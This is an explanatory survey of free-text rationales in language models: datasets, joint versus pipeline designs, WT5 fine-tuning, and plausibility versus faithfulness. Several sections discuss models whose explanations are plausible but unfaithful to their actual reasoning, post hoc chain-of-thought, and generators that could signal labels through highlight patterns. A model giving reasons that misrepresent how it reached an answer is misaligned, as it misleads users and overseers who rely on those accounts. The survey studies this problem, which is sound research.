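# Free-text rationales from language models: generating explanations with answers, and prompting for them with a few examples

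## What a free-text rationale is

A free-text rationale is a sentence or two, in ordinary language, that a language model gives to explain an answer. The answer might be whether a film review is favourable, which option in a quiz question is correct, or whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers use "rationale" and "explanation" for the same thing. "Free-text" distinguishes these rationales from extractive ones, which consist only of words or passages marked in the input.

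A question from the dataset in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) shows the difference between free-text and extractive rationales. The question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", and the choices are "have fun" (the correct answer), "tasty" and "indigestion". The human-written rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." An extractive rationale could only underline words in the question, most obviously "hamburger with friends". Those words pick out the relevant part of the scene, but the question doesn't contain the fact that connects it to the answer, which is that people meet over food largely to enjoy each other's company. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) use the same example in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*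 to argue that extractive rationales necessarily fall short on tasks that require knowledge of the world.

Pronouns raise the same difficulty. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, a paper about training a model to explain its answers, discuss the sentence "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence". "They" refers to the city government, because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, while protesters applying for a permit don't usually fear it from the city government. The sentence doesn't state that reason. In a film review that says "the acting was terrible", by contrast, marking those words gives a good reason for calling the review negative, so an extractive rationale is enough.

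Rajani and colleagues measured the gap between highlighted words and free text. Their annotators highlighted words in each question and also wrote a free-text explanation, and the researchers then trained BERT, a Google model for classifying text, to choose among the three answers. With the question hidden, BERT chose correctly 53.0% of the time from the highlighted words and 84.5% of the time from the free text. With the question shown, it chose correctly 70.0% of the time with the highlighted words and 89.8% with the free text, compared with 63.8% with no explanation. Some of the free text's advantage must come from revealing the answer, since the annotators knew the right answer and 58% of their explanations contain it.

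### How a model comes to write one

A language model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in the input and everything in the output so far, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the output and repeats the step until the model produces a token that marks the end. For an input $x$ and output tokens $y_1, \dots, y_U$, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

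$$p(y_1,\dots,y_U \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{U} p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Such a model writes its answer and rationale as a single piece of text. Given a negative review and the instruction to explain, the model of Narang and colleagues outputs something like "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Each token depends on those before it, so the order matters. If the answer comes first (predict-then-explain), the rationale can depend on the answer but cannot influence it. If the rationale comes first (explain-then-predict), it can influence the answer, though it may not. Reasoning text that a model writes before its answer is called chain of thought.

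Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, much of it from the web. This training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights through further training on examples of a particular task. Narang and colleagues fine-tuned two models from Google's T5 family, "Base" with about 220 million weights and a larger one with around 11 billion. To train such a model to generate explanations, researchers use inputs paired with the gold label (the answer marked correct in the dataset) and a rationale that a person wrote.

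Few-shot prompting does not change the model's weights. The user puts a few worked examples into the model's input, each with a question, an answer and a reason, then adds a new question, and the model continues the pattern. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (2021), Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues did this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, fitting between 28 and 45 examples into each input. They also fine-tuned smaller models on 48 examples, which does change the weights. Researchers often call both methods "few-shot".

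Marasović and colleagues used GPT-3 through an API (application programming interface). The model runs on OpenAI's computers, and users pay to send it text and get text back. They don't need the hardware to run the model themselves, but they are limited in what they can learn about it. Wiegreffe and colleagues, for instance, tested T5 by adding noise to its internal representation of the input and by computing which input words its output was most sensitive to. Neither test is possible for someone who can only send and receive text.

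### The tasks and the datasets

Much of the research on free-text rationales uses two tasks. In natural language inference, the model classifies the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if it conflicts with the premise, and neutral otherwise. In commonsense question answering, the model picks one of several answers to a question about everyday life. Five datasets with human-written rationales appear repeatedly in this research.

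| Dataset | Task | Size | Example input and answer | Human rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Natural language inference | About 569,000 sentence pairs | Premise: an adult in black holds a stick. Hypothesis: an adult walks away empty-handed. Answer: contradiction | "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." |
| CoS-E | Commonsense questions | 8,560 questions (version 1.0); 10,962 (version 1.11) | Why could people not understand the drunk man? Answer: slurred speech | "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking." |
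| ECQA | Commonsense questions | 10,962 questions | Where is a frisbee in play likely to be? Answer: air | A frisbee is a disc for skimming through the air in an outdoor game (shortened) |
| ComVE | Picking the statement that makes no sense | 11,997 pairs of statements | John puts a turkey, or an elephant, into the fridge. Answer: the elephant | "An elephant is much bigger than a fridge." |
| SBIC | Judging whether a post is offensive | 44,671 posts | "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". Answer: offensive | It implies that women are less qualified |

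The oldest of the five is *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which added explanations to the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset. The dataset's premises are image captions, for which crowdworkers had written one hypothesis per label (Kumar and Talukdar, *NILE*, 2020). Camburu and colleagues gave other workers each pair with its label and had them highlight the words that mattered before writing the explanation. Many workers used templates, such as "just because [full premise] doesn't mean [full hypothesis]". The researchers detected these explanations, 11% of the total, and had them rewritten. They then graded a sample of 1,000 and found an error rate of 9.6% overall and nearly 20% for entailment. Entailment is awkward to explain because the hypothesis is often little more than part of the premise, which leaves hardly anything to add.

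Both CoS-E and ECQA explain questions from CommonsenseQA, a set of about 12,000 questions (*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models*, 2023) drawn from ConceptNet, a large network of everyday concepts. Crowdworkers had to write each question so that it distinguished between three concepts with the same relation to a common source, which makes the answer hard to guess from loose association (Wang, Liang and colleagues, *Does It Make Sense?*, 2019). CoS-E, which includes the hamburger question, has one annotator per question, and its quality is uneven. For a question about what one fills with ink to print, Narang and colleagues found the rationale "health complications". Wiegreffe and colleagues say the problems are in version 1.11, which has five choices per question, compared with three in version 1.0. Marasović and colleagues advise against using CoS-E now that ECQA exists.

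*Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, 2021) introduces ECQA, a dataset designed to improve on CoS-E with explanations that justify the right choice and refute every wrong one. For the frisbee question, CoS-E offers "A frisbee floats on air", while ECQA also rules out the park, the roof and the tree. ECQA's explanations average 49.5 words, against 6.8 in CoS-E. Three judges compared the two on 100 questions and preferred ECQA overall in 92% of cases. Marasović and colleagues use only the part of each ECQA explanation that supports the correct answer, to match the other datasets.

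Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020) built ComVE, described in *SemEval-2020 Task 4*, by expanding a pilot of 2,021 pairs and collecting three reasons for each nonsensical statement. Each reason had to do more than negate the statement. In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) created SBIC by asking workers whether a post was offensive, which group it targeted and what stereotype it implied. Marasović and colleagues later combined these answers into sentences that serve as rationales, so the rationale for an offensive post names the implied stereotype. Every inoffensive post gets the same sentence, and a model can explain all of those posts acceptably by learning it. This makes overall SBIC scores easy to misread.

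In all five datasets, people explained why an answer is right, not how a model arrived at it. A model fine-tuned on these rationales learns how people justify answers, but the rationales it generates may not describe how it reached its own answers.

### Notation for who sees what

Wiegreffe and colleagues use three letters to distinguish the possible arrangements: I for the input, O for the answer (the task's output) and R for the rationale. An arrow points from what a model receives to what it produces, and a semicolon separates two models.

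- I→OR is the joint model, or self-rationalizing model. It receives the hamburger question with its choices and outputs both "have fun" and a reason.
- I→R;R→O is the pipeline. The first model receives the question and writes a rationale; the second receives the rationale and the three choices, without the question, and picks an answer.
- IO→R is the post hoc explainer. It receives the question together with the answer "have fun", which may come from another model or from the dataset, and writes a reason for it.

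The joint model of Wiegreffe and colleagues gives its answer before its rationale (I→OR). A joint model that writes its rationale first is I→RO. The notation also distinguishes two kinds of system that are both called pipelines. In a strict pipeline, the second model sees only the rationale and the answer choices. In the main system of Rajani and colleagues, the second model also sees the question (I→R;IR→O), so it can ignore the rationale and answer from the question.

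### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier research often confused, though an explanation can have either without the other. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning the model used to reach its answer.

Suppose a model gets the premise that a man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis that a man is sleeping. It answers "contradiction" and explains that nobody can lean over a truck and sleep at the same time. This rationale is plausible, because most people would accept it. Camburu and colleagues cite a finding that words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictory hypotheses in the underlying dataset, and that a model that sees only the hypothesis gets 67% of the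 labels right, about twice the rate of chance. If the word "sleeping" alone produced the answer, and the model would have answered the same for a premise about a man in bed, then the rationale is unfaithful. The faithful rationale would be that the hypothesis contains the word "sleeping", though people would not find it convincing.

Camburu and colleagues thought explanations offered some protection against shortcuts. They trained one model to write explanations from the hypothesis alone and another to predict labels from it. On the same 100 examples, about 7 explanations and 66 labels were correct. So the shortcuts that reveal a label are mostly not enough to produce a correct explanation. This doesn't rule out the case above, though, because a model given both the premise and the hypothesis could use the shortcut for its label and the premise for its explanation.

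A sensible explanation can still mislead people if it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. They also argue that people can't measure faithfulness by rating explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring how useful an explanation is doesn't show whether it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted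 and would make better decisions, even though the highlights misrepresented the model every time.

Plausibility, by contrast, depends on human judgment. Marasović and colleagues asked three annotators whether each explanation justified the answer, scoring "yes" as 1, "weak yes" as ⅔, "weak no" as ⅓ and "no" as 0. The result depends on who the annotators are, since a layperson may find a medical explanation convincing where a doctor sees the flaw. A related measure, simulatability, is how much a rationale helps a human or machine observer predict the model's answers.

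Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be strictly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and so loses information, and on some inputs it won't match that reasoning. They therefore want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, instead of rejecting a method because of one counterexample.

### From e-SNLI to reasoning models

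Extractive rationales came first. In 2008, Zaidan and Eisner had people mark the telling passages in film reviews. e-SNLI, released in 2018, was the first large dataset of free-text rationales for natural language inference. The models trained on it were recurrent networks that had to learn to write explanations almost from scratch. In 2019, Rajani and colleagues started instead from GPT, which was already trained on ordinary text, and in 2020 Narang and colleagues used T5 to generate the answer and explanation as a single output. GPT-3 appeared the same year and made it possible to get rationales by putting a few examples in the input. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported that large models answered better when prompted to write out a chain of thought first. Today's reasoning models routinely write a chain of thought, often a long one, and then give the user an answer with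 a separate, usually shorter explanation. A single output thus contains two texts that could each be taken for the model's reasons, and neither is necessarily faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a July 2026 position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, counts both chains of thought and explanations of finished answers as self-explanations, and judges them highly plausible but of questionable faithfulness.

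## Why one model gives both the answer and the rationale

A system can produce the answer or the rationale first, and it can use one model or two. With I, O and R again standing for input, answer and rationale, the probability of a particular answer and rationale splits in two ways:

$$p(O,R \mid I) = p(O \mid I)\; p(R \mid I,O)$$

$$p(O,R \mid I) = p(R \mid I)\; p(O \mid I,R)$$

Both equations hold for any probability distribution, so neither order is mathematically preferable. The top equation describes predict-then-explain, where the rationale can depend on both the input and the answer. The bottom one describes explain-then-predict, where the rationale can depend only on the input, and the answer can then depend on the rationale but doesn't have to, because the input still contains the question.

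A strict pipeline withholds the input from the model that picks the answer, so that model can't use the input to bypass the rationale. This replaces $p(O \mid I,R)$ with $p(O \mid R)$, which loses nothing only if the rationale contains everything in the input that is relevant to the answer. Researchers call this assumption sufficiency.

A post hoc explainer and a joint model that answers first both follow the top equation. The post hoc explainer uses separate sets of weights for the answer and the rationale, while the joint model uses one set for both.

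### The pipeline's guarantee

The phrase "faithful by construction" comes from research on extractive rationales. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) built a system called FRESH, in which one model extracts a snippet of a document and a separate classifier, trained only on such snippets, picks the label. However complicated the classifier is, it receives only the snippet, so the rest of the document can't directly influence its output. Similarly, if the classifier in a free-text pipeline receives only the rationale, then the answer came from the rationale.

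The guarantee covers the classifier but not the model that extracts the highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that the extracting model could choose a label itself and signal it through the pattern of its highlights, for instance by their position or the number of commas they include. To test for such signals, they trained a classifier on the highlight pattern alone, with the words removed. On news stories in four categories, it predicted the label 35% to 42% of the time for the three systems they tested, including FRESH, compared with 25% by chance. This doesn't prove that the original classifiers used the signal, but nothing in the design prevents it. A free-text rationale gives the generator even more ways to signal a label, since it chooses every word.

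### The 2018 comparison

Camburu and colleagues trained models on e-SNLI that answer first and others that explain first. Their answer-first model encoded the premise and hypothesis with a recurrent network, then passed the result to a label classifier and to a decoder that wrote the explanation. The decoder also received a label as the first word of its output, which was the gold label during training and the classifier's prediction at test time. This model got 83.96% of labels right, almost the same as the 84.01% of a model with no explanations. The researchers read its explanations for the first 100 test pairs. Of the 80 pairs it had labelled correctly, only 34.68% had a correct explanation.

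Their explain-first system was a strict pipeline of two separately trained networks. Label accuracy fell to 81.59%, but 49.8% of the explanations were correct. Adding attention, which lets the generator use individual words of the two sentences as it writes, raised label accuracy to 81.71% and the share of correct explanations to 64.27%. The researchers concluded that they had traded a little accuracy for more confidence that a correct label had the right reasons behind it.

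The two models differed in more than order. The researchers chose the best version of the answer-first model by label accuracy, but chose the best pipeline by how well it predicted human explanations. Only the pipeline had an attention mechanism. These differences probably explain some of the gap in explanation quality. The generator also matters a great deal. In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar rebuilt the pipeline from models already trained on large amounts of text, using GPT-2 to write explanations and RoBERTa to classify the pairs. It labelled 86.22% of pairs correctly, and annotators accepted about 92% of the explanations that came with correct labels. The two papers used different judges, so the 64% and the 92% aren't strictly comparable.

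### The same question with T5

Wiegreffe and colleagues fine-tuned a separate T5-Base model for each arrangement, which removes most of those differences. They compared the models' rationales using the same classifier, which they had trained on human rationales. The classifier never received the question or the sentence pair, but for CoS-E it did receive the answer choices. The table shows how often each model picked the gold label.

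| What the model received | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale only | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Joint model's rationale only | 90.52% | 62.00% | 53.15% |
| Pipeline's rationale only | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |
| Input and human rationale | 98.72% | 90.42% | 80.84% |
| Input only, trained to answer | 90.95% | 69.16% | 61.75% |
| Input only, trained to answer and explain (joint model) | 90.81% | 64.84% | 55.61% |

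The joint model's rationales pointed to the gold label more often than the pipeline's on every dataset, by about 8 points on the two versions of CoS-E and 1.4 points on e-SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute this to how the pipeline's generator is trained. It learns from rationales without being given the answers they justify, so it has to infer which answer to support. That is easier on e-SNLI, which has about 549,000 training examples and three labels, than on CoS-E v1.0, which has 7,610 training examples and 6,387 different answer options.

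But the joint model has an advantage on this test that has little to do with explaining well. It writes the rationale after the answer, so it can repeat the answer in the rationale. For the hamburger question it output "have fun", followed by "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". The judge can recover the answer from that sentence, which explains nothing. On all three datasets, the judge's score with joint rationales is within three points of the joint model's own accuracy, as one would expect if the rationales mostly reveal the answer. *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022), a framework for checking measures of this kind, treats the predicted answer alone as the "rationale" that should score highest, because nothing is more consistent with an answer than the answer itself.

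Wiegreffe and colleagues also measured how much adding a rationale to the question helps a model predict the gold label. Human rationales raised the model's score by 7.77 points on e-SNLI, 21.26 on CoS-E v1.0 and 19.09 on v1.11. Rationales from the joint model lowered it by 0.86, 6.21 and 6.06 points, and those from the pipeline lowered it by about twice as much (1.63, 12.11 and 12.77). The researchers acknowledge that a low score may mean either that the rationale is bad or that it is a good argument for a wrong answer.

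### When a good rationale is not enough

A strict pipeline would perform worse even with a flawless generator. In the table, a classifier given only the human-written rationale scores lower than one also given the input, by 1.05 points on e-SNLI, 5.58 on CoS-E v1.0 and 12.21 on CoS-E v1.11. Since people wrote these rationales, a generator's mistakes can't explain the gap.

Suppose the generator receives the hamburger question and produces the human rationale, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The classifier then receives only that sentence and the three choices, "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", so it has no information that the question was about what people are trying to do. If the question had been what the hamburger was like, "tasty" would be the right choice. Here "good time" is close enough to "have fun" that the classifier can probably pick the right answer,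 but it is matching phrases instead of answering a question. The rationale is missing this information because people write explanations to go alongside a question and leave out what the question already says.

The loss is small on e-SNLI because Camburu and colleagues asked annotators for explanations that make sense by themselves, preferring "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". A classifier given only the human-written explanations picked the right label 96.83% of the time. But an explanation can still fit two labels. In their example, "A woman is a person" explains both why "a woman is in the park" entails "a person is in the park" and why it contradicts "there is no person in the park".

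*LIREx* (2020) found the same dependence on context in a system whose classifier receives both the sentence pair and generated explanations. Removing the sentence pair lowered accuracy far more than removing the explanations did. Researchers could choose to collect only self-contained rationales, but Wiegreffe and colleagues object that the task would still be unnatural.

### Size, errors and ease of training

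Joint models also have a practical advantage in size. The T5 pipeline uses two copies of T5-Base, so it has twice as many weights as the joint model. This saving applies when each task needs its own fine-tuned model, but not with a large model that takes instructions, since the same weights can write a rationale in one call and choose an answer in the next.

*NLX-GPT* (Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis, 2022) reports that its joint model for answering questions about images ran 15 times faster than the best earlier system, which used separate models. Merging the models can't account for most of this speedup, because all the earlier systems in the comparison first ran a slow step that picks out regions of the image, and the joint model skips that step. One of those two-model systems had only 142 million weights, about half as many as the others, but took almost as long to run.

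Joining the tasks did not always improve accuracy either. NLX-GPT beat the best two-model system on questions about images (83.07% against 80.5%) but lost on a version of e-SNLI with images as premises (73.91% against 79.5%). *Harnessing the Power of Multi-Task Pretraining for Ground-Truth Level Natural Language Explanations* (2022) notes that each part of a modular system needs separate maintenance when the system is used on new data, but also that NLX-GPT needs extra modules for some tasks.

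Cascading errors are a more serious problem for the strict pipeline. If the rationale is bad, the classifier has no other input to use. The T5 pipeline was less accurate than the joint model by 1.70 points on e-SNLI, 11.37 on CoS-E v1.0 and 10.16 on v1.11. The cause seems to be the missing question rather than the use of two models. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared four systems built from T5-Base. In two of them, one network learned both to answer and to explain, while in the other two a separate classifier received the rationale together with the question. The largest changes in accuracy were 0.47 points on e-SNLI and 2.10 on CoS-E v1.0, and neither was statistically significant. Giving the classifier the question as well therefore recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it no longer guarantees that the answer depends on the rationale alone.

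Errors also cascade in joint models, but in the other direction. A model that answers first goes on to justify its answer even when it is wrong. Joint models can also be less accurate than a model that only answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that training T5-Base to explain as well as answer lowered its accuracy by 0.14 points on e-SNLI, 4.32 on CoS-E v1.0 and 6.14 on v1.11. Hase and colleagues started from the same model and saw no significant loss, possibly because theirs produced the answer and the explanation in separate runs, with a different input prefix for each.

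Training a joint model has become much simpler since 2018. Camburu and colleagues had to balance two losses, the quantities that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

The explanation's loss is a sum over many words and would otherwise outweigh the label's, so they tried nine values of α and chose 0.6. Narang and colleagues needed no such weight because their model generates the label and explanation as a single piece of text. They trained T5 in the usual way and put the word "explain" before the input when they wanted an explanation. The same training set could also include examples without explanations.

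This simplicity is an advantage mainly over pipelines whose two halves are trained together. Choosing words is a discrete step, and the error signal that adjusts the weights can't pass back through it. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to get around this, but Jain and colleagues describe it as unstable and sensitive to its settings. They instead trained the halves separately, as was also done for the T5 pipeline, and separate training is hardly more difficult than training a joint model.

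### One rationale for every possible answer

Pipelines still have an important advantage over answer-first models because someone can edit the rationale and see whether the answer changes. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes two meanings of faithfulness on this basis. "Explanatory" faithfulness is the usual sense. "Causal" faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the rationale, so the rationale has to come first. An answer-first joint model can therefore be faithful only in the explanatory sense.

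Kumar and Talukdar argue, however, that explain-then-predict systems may still be post hoc, even though the rationale comes first. A generator trained to explain the correct label must first infer what that label is. The templates that e-SNLI's explanations tend to follow also differ by label, with "X implies Y" for entailment and "just because" for neutral, so the classifier only has to recognise the template. In that case the generator has already chosen the label, and the rationale only passes it to the classifier. Research on chain of thought has since raised the same possibility for models that reason before answering. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when models already strongly favoured one answer to a question, they mostly gave the same answer with and without the reasoning. Unfaithful reasoning was more common when the initial preference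 was weak, so post hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning may be different problems.

NILE, the system that Kumar and Talukdar propose, takes the decision away from the generator. It has three generators, each a fine-tuned GPT-2, and each trained only on explanations for one label. For any sentence pair, one writes a case for entailment, one for contradiction and one for neutral. A RoBERTa model then scores each case, usually with the sentence pair alongside it, and the system outputs the label whose case scores highest:

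$$\hat{O} = \arg\max_{x}\; s(I, R_x)$$

Here $R_x$ is the rationale for label $x$ and $s$ is the score. The winning rationale becomes the explanation. For example, suppose the premise is that a man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is that he is touching it. The contradiction generator must still produce a reason why he can't be touching the truck, and the scorer has to reject it.

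NILE labelled about 91% of test pairs correctly, compared with 91.49% for a model that never used explanations and 86.22% for the rebuilt pipeline. A version whose scorer received only the three explanations, without the sentence pair, scored between 84% and 88%, which fits the finding that rationales alone are often not sufficient. NILE's gain over the pipeline was larger on MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied text that none of the systems had trained on. There NILE labelled about 73% of pairs correctly, compared with 56% for the pipeline and 79% for the model without explanations.

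Kumar and Talukdar noticed a flaw in their own design. The scorer could identify the label from the form of an explanation, check the sentence pair for that label, and ignore what the explanation says. To prevent this, they added training examples that matched a sentence pair with an explanation for the correct label taken from another pair, and trained the scorer to rank these explanations below the genuine one. They then tested the system by replacing each explanation with a random one for the same label. Without the extra examples, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to between 88% and 90%. With them, it fell from about 91% to between 32% and 35%, roughly the rate of guessing among three labels.

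When the researchers removed the sentence pair and kept the explanations, the version without the extra training reached 69% to 75% and the version with it only 41% to 46%. This test alone makes the first version look more dependent on its explanations, although the swap shows that their content had little effect on its labels. The swap is limited too, because the researchers had trained NILE to reject mismatched explanations, and that training should make it collapse when given them. The collapse shows that the explanation has to fit the sentence pair, but the scorer might check the fit and still choose the label on other grounds.

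NILE is also large, with about 1.16 billion weights across three GPT-2 generators of about 345 million each and a scorer of 125 million. Using one generator per label is feasible with three fixed labels, but not on CommonsenseQA, where every question has its own choices. Hase and colleagues solved this with a single generator that receives each choice in turn and writes a rationale for it. After a correction for rationales that give the answer away, its rationales on CoS-E helped an observer predict the system's answers, while those of an answer-first joint model did not.

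### Does a shared network make the rationale faithful?

Narang and colleagues, who did most to simplify joint models, also raise the main objection to them. They write that their approach "does not guarantee that the produced explanation actually explains the specific reasons" for a prediction, and that the model could make up a reasonable-sounding one. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe how this could happen. A large network trained both to choose labels and to imitate human rationales has enough capacity to learn the two skills separately, with little information shared between them.

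Sammani and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that a separate model's explanation has no connection to the reasoning behind the answer, whereas a joint model's explanation is "intrinsic" and tied to that reasoning. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) similarly distinguishes self-explaining models from post hoc methods, which explain a model that is already trained and fixed.

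When a joint model writes its rationale, it can use internal values it computed while choosing the answer, which a separate explainer usually can't access. But nothing in training requires the model to use them, since training only rewards text that resembles a human explanation. Sammani and colleagues also mention that their model can explain another model's answer if given that answer as input. Such an explanation can't draw on the reasoning that produced the answer, because that reasoning happened in a different network. A sensible explanation from a joint model is therefore no evidence of the connection they claim between the explanation and the reasoning behind the answer.

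The claim may be appealing partly because of a different kind of system. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) says that self-explaining methods are typically more faithful than post hoc ones because the model makes its prediction from the explanation. Systems like FRESH work this way, but a joint model that answers first does not, so the connection between its answers and rationales has to be tested by experiment. Wiegreffe and colleagues added noise to the input, traced which words mattered, and found that answers and rationales were associated, which they describe as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The terminology has also shifted. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) prompts models for an answer followed by one to three sentences of explanation in a single output, and calls the explanation a post hoc rationale.

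## Training on human-written rationales

Narang and colleagues trained T5 to explain its answers by fine-tuning it on human-written rationales. They changed only the text of the training examples, and called the resulting model WT5, short for "Why, T5?".

### The WT5 recipe

T5 treats every task as turning one text into another. To classify a film review, it receives "sentiment:" followed by the review, and its target (the text it should learn to output) is "negative" or "positive". Narang and colleagues added the word "explain" to the start of the input, and added "explanation:" and the human rationale after the label in the target. They left out both additions when an example had no rationale. The table shows a shortened review in each form.

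| | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| With a rationale | explain sentiment: We both thought the acting was terrible! | negative explanation: the acting was terrible |
| Without a rationale | sentiment: We both thought the acting was terrible! | negative |

Training minimises the ordinary next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{U} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

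Here $x$ is the input and $y_1, \dots, y_U$ are the target's tokens. At each position the model receives the correct tokens so far, and training raises the probability of the correct next one. If an example has no rationale, its target is only a label, so the sum stops at the end of the label and the example still trains the model to classify.

Researchers can therefore mix the two kinds of example and use every label they have, even if only a few come with rationales. The mixture works because the word "explain" distinguishes inputs whose targets include a rationale from those whose targets stop after the label. At test time, the researchers put "explain" before every input to get a rationale for each.

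The researchers kept the version of each model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples, without considering the quality of its explanations.

### Accuracy, BLEU and human ratings

Narang and colleagues scored free-text explanations with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that runs from 0 to 100. It counts how many short word sequences in the generated text also appear in a reference text, here the dataset's own explanation. The researchers considered BLEU only a loose measure of quality, so they also paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate explanations.

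The researchers had five raters judge each of 100 examples per dataset. Raters saw the input, the predicted label and the explanation, and judged whether the explanation supported the label. An explanation counted as correct if most of its raters approved it. Each batch of ten examples included a check question with a known answer. If a rater failed the check or skipped a question, the researchers discarded the batch and had it rated again.

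| | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI BLEU | e-SNLI: raters approve | CoS-E accuracy | CoS-E BLEU | CoS-E: raters approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 91.6% | 27.6 | not measured | 83.7% | not measured | not measured |
| People | 89.0% | 22.5 | 78% | 80.4% | 0.51 | 16% |
| WT5-Base | 90.9% | 32.4 | not measured | 59.4% | 4.63 | not measured |
| WT5-11B | 92.3% | 33.7 | 90% | 82.7% | 5.17 | 30% |

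In the row for people, accuracy and BLEU come from people doing the task, while the approval figures are for the datasets' own explanations. With 100 examples, a figure near 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the 12-point gap on e-SNLI is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Narang and colleagues conclude that WT5-11B answers and explains at a human or superhuman level. The e-SNLI ratings support the claim about explanations better than the CoS-E ratings. On CoS-E, the model beat a very low human standard, since raters rejected 70% of the model's explanations even though it answered 83% of the questions correctly. The raters also judged only whether an explanation supported the predicted label, so a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer could pass.

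The model's BLEU scores are higher than people's on both datasets. The researchers think the model learned quirks of each dataset's explanations, which a person writing a fresh explanation wouldn't reproduce, so they don't take the higher scores to mean that its explanations are better.

### Fewer rationales, and none for the target dataset

To find out how many explanations the method needs, Narang and colleagues removed most of them from the training data and kept all the labels. On e-SNLI, accuracy hardly changed and BLEU fell gradually. With only 100 explanations left, WT5-11B still scored above the best earlier system, which had trained on all of them. On CoS-E, accuracy and BLEU both stayed level down to 100 explanations. BLEU was only about 5 even with full training, so its stability is weak evidence that quality didn't drop, but the researchers also read the explanations and found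 them similar in quality to those from full training.

Extractive rationales needed far more examples than free-text explanations. On a set of 1,600 film reviews, the model's highlights overlapped reasonably well with people's when 1,000 reviews were annotated, but the overlap was close to zero with 100. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, 10,000 annotated examples gave reasonable results and fewer gave a score of zero. Narang and colleagues suggest that producing many separate passages takes more supervision than writing a single explanation.

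They then trained WT5-11B on a mixture of e-SNLI, which has explanations, and MultiNLI, which has only labels, to see whether it could explain its answers on MultiNLI. Raters approved 82% of its MultiNLI explanations, and it labelled 91.5% of pairs correctly. In one pair, the premise says that someone passed instructions to pilots, and the hypothesis adds that the instructions were about how to engage. The model answered "neutral" and explained that the instructions "could be about anything, not necessarily how to engage". The same method also worked for transfer between two sets of film reviews, where raters approved 94% of the highlighted passages.

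Transfer from one task to another was less reliable. To get a model trained to explain e-SNLI to explain CoS-E questions too, the researchers had to present the questions as inference problems by relabelling them "premise:", and add a list of three choices to every e-SNLI input. The model then explained most questions but not all. The researchers published selected examples without ratings, and even some of these explain little. For example, to explain why one can get a bass fiddle at a music store, the model wrote only that a bass fiddle is an instrument.

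### What crowdworkers write

WT5 imitates its training data, and some of that data is poor. One CoS-E question is about what a little girl who objects to kissing boys thinks boys have. The answer is "cooties", and the human rationale is "american horror comedy film directed", apparently part of a description of the 2014 film *Cooties*. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) review 65 datasets of explanations in *Teach Me to Explain* and report that the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" is the rationale for 529 different questions in CoS-E v1.11. They suspect that a single annotator was responsible.

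CoS-E had fewer rules and checks than e-SNLI, but e-SNLI has problems too. Its workers wrote an average of 860 explanations each, and Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that a model can overfit to the habits of a small group of annotators. They also report that e-SNLI's explanations, even after the rewriting, largely follow 28 templates. They don't consider every template a defect, because some tasks naturally produce explanations of a certain form. For quality control, they recommend that a second group of workers edit what the first group wrote, which would make rationales even more expensive to collect.

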